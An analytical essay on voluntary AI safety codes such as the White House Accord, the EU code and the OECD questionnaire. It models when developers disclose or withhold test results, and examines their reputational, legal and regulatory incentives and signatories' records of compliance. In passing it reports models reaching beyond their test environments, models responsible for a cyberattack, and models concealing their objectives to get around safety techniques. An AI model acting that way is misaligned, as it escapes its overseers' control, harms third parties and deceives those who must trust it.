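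*V* = [50(1 − *p*) + *p*(*t*/100)(*t*/2)] / [(1 − *p*) + *p*(*t*/100)]

A tested developer publishes if its score is above *V*, so the threshold is the score at which *t* = *V*. Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation:

*pt*² + 200(1 − *p*)*t* − 10,000(1 − *p*) = 0

Its positive solution simplifies to *t* = 100*s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the square root of 1 − *p*. The threshold is 41.4 if half of developers have results (*s* = 0.707) and 24.0 if nine in ten do (*s* = 0.316).

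| Probability that a developer has results (*p*) | Threshold if publishing is free | Share of all developers that stay silent | Threshold if publishing costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.4 | 71% | 51.8 |
| 0.75 | 33.3 | 50% | 44.1 |
| 0.9 | 24.0 | 32% | 35.4 |
| 0.99 | 9.1 | 10% | 23.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 20.0 |

The third column assumes free publication and includes developers that have nothing to publish. The last column comes from setting *t* − 10 equal to *V*.

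A duty to test therefore leaves fewer developers silent, even without a duty to publish. If a code raises the share of tested developers from half to nine in ten, the threshold for publishing drops from 41 to 24, and the silent share falls from 71% to 32%. Part of that fall comes from developers with middling results, who could previously pass for untested but now do better by publishing. But if publishing costs 10, the threshold is still 20 even when every developer is tested, so a duty to test cannot replace a duty to publish when publishing is expensive.

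Outsiders must also know about the duty and believe that companies obey it. Otherwise, they will keep excusing silence even if developers test more.

Signatories of the White House Accord agreed to monitor their models for biological and other threats, but they didn't commit to publishing what they find. An outsider who believes they do this monitoring can no longer attribute a signatory's silence about biological risk to a lack of testing. The effect is probably modest, because the text doesn't specify the tests.

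Even a company that runs every test may not get a clear answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality and stays silent about low quality. The buyer can't tell whether silence means low quality or an inconclusive test, and so slightly overrates a poor product.

AI evaluations give developers a lot of room to withhold results. When a model fails at a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions. A developer can withhold a worrying result on the ground that it is preliminary. A duty to test probably works best if it specifies the test and what counts as a result.

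### Whether people treat silence as bad news

The calculations so far assume that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in the laboratory. In their game, a sender knows a quality score and decides whether to report it to a receiver, who then judges the quality. The sender may withhold the score but can't misstate it, so the receiver can rely on any report.

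Senders reported good scores and withheld bad ones, and they disclosed less often than the theory predicts. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about missing scores unless they had repeated feedback. Senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who expected receivers to be more credulous tended to withhold more. So withholding was mostly a sensible response to how receivers behaved, and misunderstanding the game can't fully explain it.

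Even a minority of credulous outsiders, who read nothing into silence, can keep many developers silent. Suppose a share *n* of outsiders is credulous and rates a silent developer at 50, while everyone else correctly rates it at *t*/2. If developers care about average opinion, the threshold satisfies *t* = 50*n* + (1 − *n*)*t*/2, which gives *t* = 100*n*/(1 + *n*). If a quarter of outsiders are credulous, developers below 20 stay silent, as they do when publishing costs 10. If half are credulous, the threshold rises to about 33.

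Readers of AI safety documents rarely get feedback that could correct their guesses about unpublished test results, because they may never learn those results. A receiver in a laboratory experiment, by contrast, can play many rounds and see how often a missing score was a bad one.

Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, found a similar gap in supermarkets. He compared nutrition labels and checkout-scanner data for salad dressings before and after the US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made labels compulsory on most foods. Under the voluntary system, all low-fat dressings carried a label and most higher-fat dressings did not. Unraveling had started with the best products, as the theory predicts, but stopped well short of the worst. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, and sales of the fattest fell significantly once they had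 to carry a label.

The decline in sales doesn't by itself prove that shoppers had been credulous. In the example where publishing costs 10, outsiders reason perfectly and rate every silent developer at 10. If a law forced all of them to publish, the rating of a developer with a score of zero would fall by 10 points, and the rating of one with a score of 18 would rise by 8. Compulsory disclosure hurts the worst companies whenever their silence had led outsiders to group them with better ones. But Mathios describes labelling as cheap and credible, so cost alone is unlikely to explain why such different dressings all went unlabelled. Shoppers' credulity is probably part of the explanation, given how people behaved in the laboratory.

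Unraveling will probably stall sooner for AI than it did for salad dressing, because fat content is a single number that a laboratory can measure and most shoppers have some idea what it means.

### What a frontier developer can afford to reveal

A frontier developer loses much more by publishing some facts than others. The table applies the theory to the main kinds of information that codes cover. The second column shows the loss to a developer with good practices, because that loss determines how much an outsider can infer from silence.

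| Information | Cost of publishing for a careful developer | Reasonable inference from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on well-known capability tests | Low, and good scores attract customers | The scores are probably poor |
| Whether a safety framework exists | Low | The company probably has none |
| Who tested the model from outside, and for how long | Low | Outside testing was probably brief or absent |
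| Whether the model passed its tests for biological or cyber risk | Low to moderate | The results may be bad or inconclusive |
| The detailed questions and answers from those tests | High, since they could help an attacker | Little |
| How the company protects its model weights | High, since the details could help a thief | Little |
| The sources of training data | High, because of rivals and copyright claims | Little about safety |
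| Serious incidents | Moderate, since careful companies detect more of them | Either nothing happened or the company is hiding it |

Developers can sometimes make disclosure less risky by publishing a test's result without its method. For example, a company can state that its model stayed below a biological risk threshold, and name the specialists who checked, without publishing any test questions. Readers should therefore be more suspicious of a missing result than of a missing method. If a company withholds everything about a test, citing danger, that explains why it withheld the method but not the result.

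Some facts are good news for one audience and bad news for another. A high score on a test of hacking ability may worry a regulator and impress an investor. Grossman assumed that all buyers were identical and so agreed on which products were better. A developer whose audiences disagree may withhold a result to avoid alarming one of them, or publish it to impress another.

### Why a common form makes silence more informative

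Grossman noted that if only a few specific facts matter, a buyer can ask for them. A general duty to disclose seems more useful when the buyer has no idea what to ask, as with a house that might have any of a thousand defects. Most people who read about AI models don't know what to ask either. With a common form, every developer gets the same specific questions, so readers don't have to think of them. Readers can see when a developer leaves a question about outside testing blank, but only a specialist is likely to notice when a long system card omits the same fact.

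A form can also make it harder for a company to report only its best results. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the salesman's data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest item reported.

Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests and gets scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 100. It publishes the top five, which average 90. A reader who knows there were 20 tests assumes the other 15 scores are below 80. If he guesses that they average 40, he gets the correct overall average, 52.5. A reader who thinks there were only five tests takes the average to be 90, which is 37.5 points too high. A form prevents this mistake if it fixes the tests in advance or requires the company to list every test it ran.

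A yes-or-no question also makes concealment riskier. A company that doesn't mention a serious incident hasn't lied, and readers can't tell whether it had one. If it has to tick "yes" or "no", it can hide an incident only by lying or leaving a conspicuous blank. The same applies to Dye's problem, in which outsiders don't know whether a company has results to disclose. If asked whether it ran a test, a company hiding bad results would have to claim falsely that it hadn't.

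A convener that uses a common form can also publish how often companies answer each question. In the 2015 version of their paper, Jin, Luca and Martin found that receivers judged silence more accurately when they could see how often senders disclosed each quality score. A convener can't reproduce this exactly, because it doesn't know the true safety quality of companies that don't answer. But it could report, for example, that nine of ten developers answered a question, and name the tenth. A column on VoxEU, an economics website, concluded more broadly that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

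A code's questions need to be narrow. Grossman warned that a legal duty to disclose every material fact leads sellers to overload buyers with irrelevant information, because they fear being sued over anything they leave out. Buyers may then be unable to use the disclosures to tell good sellers from bad ones. A voluntary code carries less legal risk, but a vague question still lets a company write several pages without giving the fact that matters.

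The OECD's questionnaire has only some of these advantages. Because companies choose how much detail to give, readers can spot a missing report more easily than a weak answer. An attentive outsider should count a missing report somewhat against Meta and xAI, but not against DeepSeek or Alibaba, which apparently can't file. Bogen and colleagues found that many people in the field barely know the questionnaire, so a company that doesn't file probably loses little.

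### Statements that outsiders can't check

All these results depend on companies telling the truth. Grossman limited his main argument to statements that a third party can verify at negligible cost, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world gives patients no useful information, because "best" is too vague to verify. In Grossman's model, buyers ignore a statement that the seller could guarantee at no cost but chooses not to.

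Careful and careless developers can both write "We take safety seriously", so the statement is not evidence of care. A developer might instead write that a named outside group spent two weeks attacking its model before release and succeeded in three attempts out of ten. The group would know if this were false, so a company with worse results can't safely make the same claim.

Many statements in a system card fall between these two. A developer may report how an internal version of its model behaved before engineers added safeguards, and only people with access to that version can repeat the test. Outsiders then have to trust the company or find someone with access to check the claim.

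Promises are even harder to verify, because nobody can check future conduct on the day a company signs. For qualities that are too difficult to describe, Grossman proposed a warranty against some failure that everyone can observe. A lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss doesn't need to explain his whole record, since a bad lawyer wouldn't want those terms. An AI developer could promise to compensate customers if its model leaks their data, and a careless developer would expect to pay more often than a careful one.

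Warranties work much less well for the worst harms, because the damage from a biological attack could exceed everything the developer owns, and most victims would have no contract with the developer. The Seoul signatories promised to hold back models whose risks they couldn't contain, but they offered no warranty, so whether outsiders should believe them depends largely on what a company would lose by breaking that promise.

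## What signatories gain by staying in, and what they lose by breaking their word

Outsiders can't check in advance whether a company will keep its promise, so they have to judge the promise by the company's incentives. A signatory may gain a better reputation, more customers, contented staff or more lenient regulators, and it may lose some of these if it breaks its word. For frontier developers, the strongest evidence concerns the legal consequences. Hardly anyone has measured how much harm a loss of reputation would do, though companies and commentators often assert that it would be serious.

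### The good name that signatories share

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat voluntary codes as clubs. In economics, a club provides a benefit that many members can enjoy at once but outsiders can't, like an uncrowded private swimming pool. The benefit of a voluntary code is mainly a good reputation. If customers and officials think well of signatories, only the companies that have signed gain from it.

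The convener of a voluntary code has to attract signatories and then stop them from slacking. A signatory that ignores the code saves the cost of following it and still benefits from the reputation that comes with signing, at least until outsiders notice that signing means little.

Suppose six companies sign a code, as with the White House Accord. Following it costs each company 12 units and raises its safety score by 30 points, and each point of reputation is worth one unit. Outsiders can't tell the signatories apart, so they give each one the group's average score. If one company ignores the code, the average falls by 30/6, or 5 points. That company saves 12 units and loses 5 in reputation, so it gains 7. But if all six ignore the code, the average falls by 30 points, and each company is 18 units worse off than if all had followed it.

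Now suppose outsiders catch a slacker with probability *d* and then judge it on its own record, which costs it the full 30 points. With *N* signatories, a company does better to follow the code if

30*d* + (1 − *d*)(30/*N*) > 12

| Signatories (*N*) | Reputation lost by slacking unnoticed | Chance of exposure needed to make slacking unprofitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | None |
| 6 | 5 | 28% |
| 16 | 1.9 | 36% |
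| 35 | 0.9 | 38% |

A company that is the only signatory follows the code without any checks, because it bears the whole loss from breaking it. As the number of signatories grows, each company's conduct has less effect on the group's average, and the chance of exposure needed to keep a company compliant approaches 40%.

Potoski and Prakash call a code's means of enforcement its "swords": outside audits, publication of the auditors' findings, and penalties from the code's sponsor. The Accord requires only outside audits of its signatories. The OECD publishes companies' answers to its questionnaire, but nobody audits them. In both cases, a company that breaks its commitments may well be less likely to be exposed than the example requires.

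Signatories of the Accord present it as good for their shared reputation. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), refers to building "trust with customers and the public". In a post included in the same article, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the commitments should raise people's confidence in every signatory's technology. The group's reputation was already somewhat damaged, since, as Mascellino notes, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

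The closest evidence that AI developers share a reputation comes from the IPO prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Anthropic gave no estimate of the damage. The warning only partly fits club theory, because companies that had signed nothing would suffer too. A code works as a club only if outsiders treat signatories better than other companies, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do so for any AI code.

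### Customers and government buyers

A business that buys access to a model can reward a careful developer through its contracts. It can ask for test results, require prompt notice of incidents, or buy from another developer. In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts advises companies to discuss these subjects with their AI suppliers. The firm also expects proposed laws to shape future contracts, but that forecast concerns legislation more than voluntary codes.

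Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand, business and financial results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The warning includes no figure for that harm, and a company has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of.

Sales in the third quarter of 2026 give little sign that customers punished developers for their incidents. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the quarter at $16.8 billion, 45% above the previous quarter. He considers this disappointing by the company's standards and attributes it mainly to the quality of its models relative to rivals'. He says Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI, although OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Customers may have cared about safety but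 cared more about performance. Revenue totals also don't show whether both companies would have grown faster without the incidents.

Government buyers have penalised Anthropic for holding to its published limits. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found the government's actions retaliatory. A divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

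Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protection. Anthropic had set the limits itself rather than taking them from any of the main codes. Even so, other developers can see that a large customer may punish a company for keeping its word, which weakens the usual assumption that buyers reward companies for doing so.

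### Staff

Skilled researchers are scarce, and they can resign, refuse work or talk to journalists. thezvi calculates that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees and over $6.6 million of revenue per employee in the year to September 2026. A company with so few people for its revenue has good reason to keep them content, though an average doesn't measure how much it would lose if one researcher left. Anthropic's prospectus also lists the loss of key staff as a risk.

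Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic have put their managers under pressure. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, many of them believe that their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed part of this and disclosed that the company had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

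A six-week delay is a real sacrifice. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling it "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the delay was meant to improve safeguards. Staff pressure may have contributed, but employees and managers could also have reached the same conclusion separately after seeing the same models.

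Neither report connects the employees' anger to a broken code. The employees objected to the danger of the models, and presumably would have done so even if their employers had signed nothing. A public promise can still help employees in an argument, because they can point to a sentence their chief executive signed. But no one has measured whether signing helps a developer recruit, or whether breaking a promise drives people away.

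### The press, ratings and investors

Journalists and rating organisations can embarrass a company by publicising a breach that might otherwise go unnoticed. Anthropic takes this seriously enough to answer the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's published rating of AI companies (*FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic*, 2025). It also maintains a public account of how it is meeting its voluntary commitments (Anthropic, 2026). The company takes some risk in publishing this account, because journalists can compare it with the company's conduct.

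But the press can also embarrass a company for seeking stricter rules. Anthropic was put on the defensive in October 2026 when a federal AI bill it had drafted leaked (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*). The company told investors that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). A reputation for caution may therefore hurt a company with some audiences even if it helps with others.

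Anthropic's change to its own safety framework is a rough test of how much a company loses by withdrawing a promise. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in early 2026. In November it completed what The Business Times calls the biggest initial public offering in history. Any damage to its reputation evidently didn't stop investors from buying, though they might have paid more if it had kept the promise.

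Share prices could eventually provide a better measure, since they react within hours. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. The rise is weak evidence that investors rewarded caution, because the shares had fallen the week before and reports of an encryption discovery were circulating that day. Researchers would need many such announcements from several listed developers to isolate the value of a promise.

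### What the EU offers signatories

The European Union offers signatories benefits more definite than a good reputation, and the AI Office delivers most of them. The main benefits are lighter paperwork, legal certainty and trust, which signatories gain by using the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to work on applying the code consistently.

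Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission also takes a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

A company that signs the code still has to carry out its measures, and even adherence is not conclusive evidence that the company has met the Act's requirements, according to the code's statement of objectives. Signatories also remain subject to the Act and its fines. A signatory that ignores the code loses the easier route to compliance, and the AI Office can compare the company's conduct with the detailed commitments it made.

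Google and xAI signed despite their complaints, which suggests they valued this offer. But no published figure, such as hours of legal work saved, supports the Commission's promise of a lighter burden. Meta evidently expected the code to burden it more than it helped.

The United States has no comparable law behind the Accord, so its government can't offer signatories an easier way to comply with one. American signatories do face a legal risk, even if the code doesn't mention it.

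### When a broken promise becomes a deception

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive consumers. Under its long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's choices. A developer that signs a code, tells customers about it and then ignores it could meet that test. The agency could act even if the code's convener had no power to punish signatories, because the offence is the misleading statement.

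The FTC has used this power to enforce voluntary codes before. American companies could join Safe Harbor, and later Privacy Shield, by publicly promising to follow its rules for handling Europeans' personal data. The agency brought dozens of cases over false claims of participation, many against companies that had let their membership lapse or had never finished joining. A false claim of membership is much easier to prove than a weakness in a developer's internal controls.

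The wording of a promise affects the risk. The FTC would struggle to show that controls weren't "robust", the word in the Accord. It could more easily show that a company had no outside auditor on a given date. The first promises of that kind came on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Signatories agreed to:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026
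- announce by the same day how they would put internal controls in place
- have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027

They also said they would "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January, a weaker promise than the other three.

A rule against deception can also make companies more guarded about what they promise. It is easier to prove that a company broke a specific promise than a vague one, and a company can avoid the risk entirely by promising nothing. Lawyers therefore have a reason to remove the details that would make a code useful. Developers that want outsiders to believe them have a reason to keep those details, but they have to accept the legal risk.

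The FTC was already investigating AI developers when the companies signed the Accord. It opened the probe in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official said the agency was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the probe also includes METR, an independent research group the two companies had used to analyse safety incidents.

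On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). They cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials suggests that investigators want to compare what the companies told customers with what happened.

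On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not confirm whether OpenAI's executives were among them. Infobae reports that by 4 November the agency had announced no formal action against either company and no testimony dates. Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency did not say at the outset whether it had found any violation.

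None of these reports says that the FTC is pursuing a breach of a voluntary code. The incidents behind the probe also came before the Accord, so a case based on them would have to rely on earlier promises or other statements. The investigation shows that a regulator will demand documents after serious incidents, but not yet that breaking a code has legal consequences. Even a successful case might not bring a fine at first, since for a first deception the agency usually obtains an order and seeks fines only if the company violates it.

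The FTC is also close to the government that convened the Accord. By early December only two of its five seats were filled, both by Republicans, according to a Reuters report carried by Boursorama, *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. President Trump had dismissed the two Democrats in 2025. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs the President's AI task force, which has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. Given these ties, the FTC might enforce the Accord vigorously, ignore breaches by favoured companies, or go after disfavoured ones.

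State governments can act on their own, so a signatory can't rely entirely on good relations with Washington. In October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law over what they described as ChatGPT's harm to minors, though the suit is unrelated to the codes.

Companies that sell shares also face the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices statements to investors. The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes three actions over AI claims in August and September 2026, after none in the first half of the year. Two concerned trading platforms or bots that the SEC alleged did not exist. In the third, the former head of the start-up GenesisAI agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and give up another $50,000 over claims about revenue, valuation and demand. These were crude alleged frauds by obscure firms,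 very different from a frontier developer overstating a safety test.

Securities law may lead companies to disclose more bad news than a voluntary code does. Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks. It told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. Companies have an incentive to disclose such risks because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue. The same incentive also leads them to fill pages with remote possibilities, and thezvi argues that Anthropic still played down the danger.

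### Promises made to head off a law

A company may also sign a code in the hope of avoiding a stricter law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett set out the theory in 2000. People who want regulation must spend time and money to get it, so companies can act first and regulate themselves just enough that what a law would add isn't worth a campaign.

Suppose a law would require 10 units of safety effort, and the public values each unit at 1. A campaign for the law costs its supporters 4 and is certain to succeed. If companies do nothing, supporters gain 10 − 4 = 6 by campaigning. If companies volunteer 6 units, a campaign would bring only 4 more units at a cost of 4, so supporters would have no reason to start one. If a campaign costs only 1, companies have to volunteer 9 units to prevent it.

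The public can do as well under the code as under the law, because it gets 6 units without a campaign, the same as its net gain from the law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett likewise found conditions under which self-regulation benefits everyone, counting the cost of political campaigning. But this holds only if the companies do what they promised. If they promise 6 units and deliver 2, and nobody notices, they have prevented the law and the public is 4 units worse off.

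The three economists used American data on toxic chemicals as evidence, in which growing membership of conservation groups was associated with larger cuts in releases. Companies seemed to respond to the threat of regulation as well as to regulation itself.

By late 2026 the political threat to AI developers was growing. In a poll that CBS News cites, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. According to The Business Times, the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. The first deadlines under the Accord came a month after the elections, as the theory would predict. But they also followed months of alarming incidents, which could have led companies to tighten their controls even without a political threat.

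### Whom the Accord serves

Critics see the Accord as a good deal for the six companies that signed it. The newsletter AI Central argues that frontier developers already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so they promised little new. The signatories also spent September calling for binding oversight, then signed something weaker. If Congress later writes the four layers into law, as the text allows, companies that helped write them will already comply, while smaller rivals will have to build everything from scratch.

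Civil society groups had objected to relying on voluntary promises even before the Accord. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. They welcomed the developers' voluntary transparency as a step forward but noted that companies decide how much to disclose. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

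The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, defends the Accord's flexibility because models change quickly and companies can adjust voluntary controls faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Outside auditors may find faults before anyone is harmed, and they don't need a government licence. If something goes wrong, a court can use the audit record to distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. The Cato Institute also thinks public promises let the FTC punish companies that break them.

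The defenders' case depends on auditors who are competent and willing to report bad news, but the Accord lets each company choose its own auditor. The Cato Institute itself points out that nobody has defined "robust" controls, that new developers don't have to join, and that smaller firms had no say in rules that may later bind them. It also worries that the executive branch has wide discretion over sanctions, and cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as an example of how officials might abuse that discretion.

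AI Central's claim that the Accord added almost nothing looks too strong after 3 December, because companies that already had everything in place wouldn't need four weeks to hire an auditor, unless the deadline was a formality. The gap between what the companies demanded and what they signed isn't good evidence of their motives. President Trump opposed new rules and wanted AI firms to police themselves, so the companies may have signed the most that he would accept.

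The signatories' conduct after signing is more informative, and it suggests that they did not want the Accord to replace a law. On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and outside evaluators working inside developers. He wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the government to have the power to block training or release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, according to Ya Libnan. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with proof of safeguards before each new threshold.

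These requests are evidence against the theory that Anthropic and OpenAI signed to avoid regulation, but the companies may still be seeking regulation that favours them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large developers can absorb fixed costs that would put small ones out of business.

Anthropic's draft bill partly supports this criticism. According to Baker Botts, the bill grew out of a framework Anthropic published in June. Under that framework, the rules would cover a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research spending exceeded $1 billion. A threshold that high would spare the start-ups that Sacks wanted to protect. But other parts of the bill would suit Anthropic. It would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation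 and incident reporting. Only the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Other federal agencies couldn't suspend a model, which would be valuable to a company in a dispute with the Pentagon.

Amodei's November proposals went further than the draft and would hurt Anthropic more. thezvi reads the prospectus as describing a business plan built on using AI to improve AI, and a compulsory wait between models would slow that work. But a company risks little by asking for a law it doesn't expect to pass. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Congress had passed nothing eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal in September, and that his new proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. The six-week delay is better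 evidence of sincerity, because it set Anthropic back regardless of what Congress did.

Anthropic has said it will host outside evaluators on its own, but thezvi notes that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. This is close to the problem in the club example. A developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, while others get much of the safety benefit. A law that binds every rival would remove that disadvantage, so a company could want one even if it had no plan to shut out smaller competitors.

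The six signatories also have conflicting interests. In the same essay, Amodei supported three bills to tighten export restrictions on advanced American technology, including the AI chips that Nvidia sells. Nvidia, which also signed the Accord, would lose business if those bills passed. The wish to head off legislation may explain some companies' signatures better than others'.

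## What signatories published after signing

All 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments later published information about what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Signatories of later codes have also published many documents, but readers often can't use them to compare companies or to confirm that a company does what it describes. It is even harder to tell how much of this the companies would have published without signing.

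### Compliance with the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories on their 30 yes-or-no indicators, using only what each company had published by 31 December 2024. They read research papers, model cards, policies and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to look for pages they had missed. A company got a point if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and nothing if the documents were inadequate or the researchers found none.

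Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. That is a lot of disagreement over yes-or-no questions, and the team blames much of it on the commitments' vague wording.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

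The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other companies. The two comparisons largely overlap because all six Forum members were among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average, so signing early probably matters less than being a large developer with the staff to write and publish documents. Forum membership also earned points directly, because one indicator covered belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. That indicator accounts for about three of the 34 points between members and non-members.

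The sixth commitment, the only one that required public reporting, is the best test of disclosure. Signatories averaged 64% on it, and only Anthropic earned all seven points. Every company reported its model's capabilities, and every company except Apple listed inappropriate uses. Seven companies discussed risks to society. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations. OpenAI ranked first overall but missed the points for limitations and appropriate uses.

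Disclosure theory predicts roughly this pattern, since a good capability score attracts customers and a safety test may bring bad news. But some of the eleven companies that reported no safety evaluations mainly sell software to other businesses, and may have had little of their own to evaluate.

The paper gives two averages for the protection of model weights, 17% and 22.9%, because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points, which gives 17%, but Palantir has all three points in the score tables, which raises the average to 22.9%. Removing those three points would lower the average for all commitments only from 53.3% to 52.7%.

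Signatories averaged 34% on rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and eight scored zero. The need for secrecy can excuse a low score on model weights, but not on rewards, because a reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it. A company that publishes nothing about such a scheme probably doesn't have one.

Other points were too easy to earn. Signatories averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, but many got full marks because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. That gave each of them four of the 30 points, as many as Apple earned in total. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. All 16 signatories also got a point for joining a forum on shared safety standards, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

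Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers were stricter about companies' own claims of compliance. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only shared information that was not already public. Salesforce pointed to its reward scheme for people who find security faults, but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

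The study's biggest gap is the lack of a comparison. The researchers scored neither companies that never signed, such as xAI or Mistral AI, nor the signatories as they were before July 2023. A score of 53% therefore describes what signatories had documented by the end of 2024, but can't show that the commitments caused any of it.

### Late and missing system cards

A score based on documents available at the end of a year also does not reflect when a company published them. A system card is most useful on the day of release, when customers are deciding whether to use the model. In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a prominent model without one.

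Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. This explanation is weak because the White House commitments covered significant public releases and made no exception for experimental ones. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments as well. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

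OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not at the frontier. This reason is consistent with the text OpenAI had signed, which covered only models more powerful than the current industry frontier. OpenAI already sold stronger models. The following month it published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a web page.

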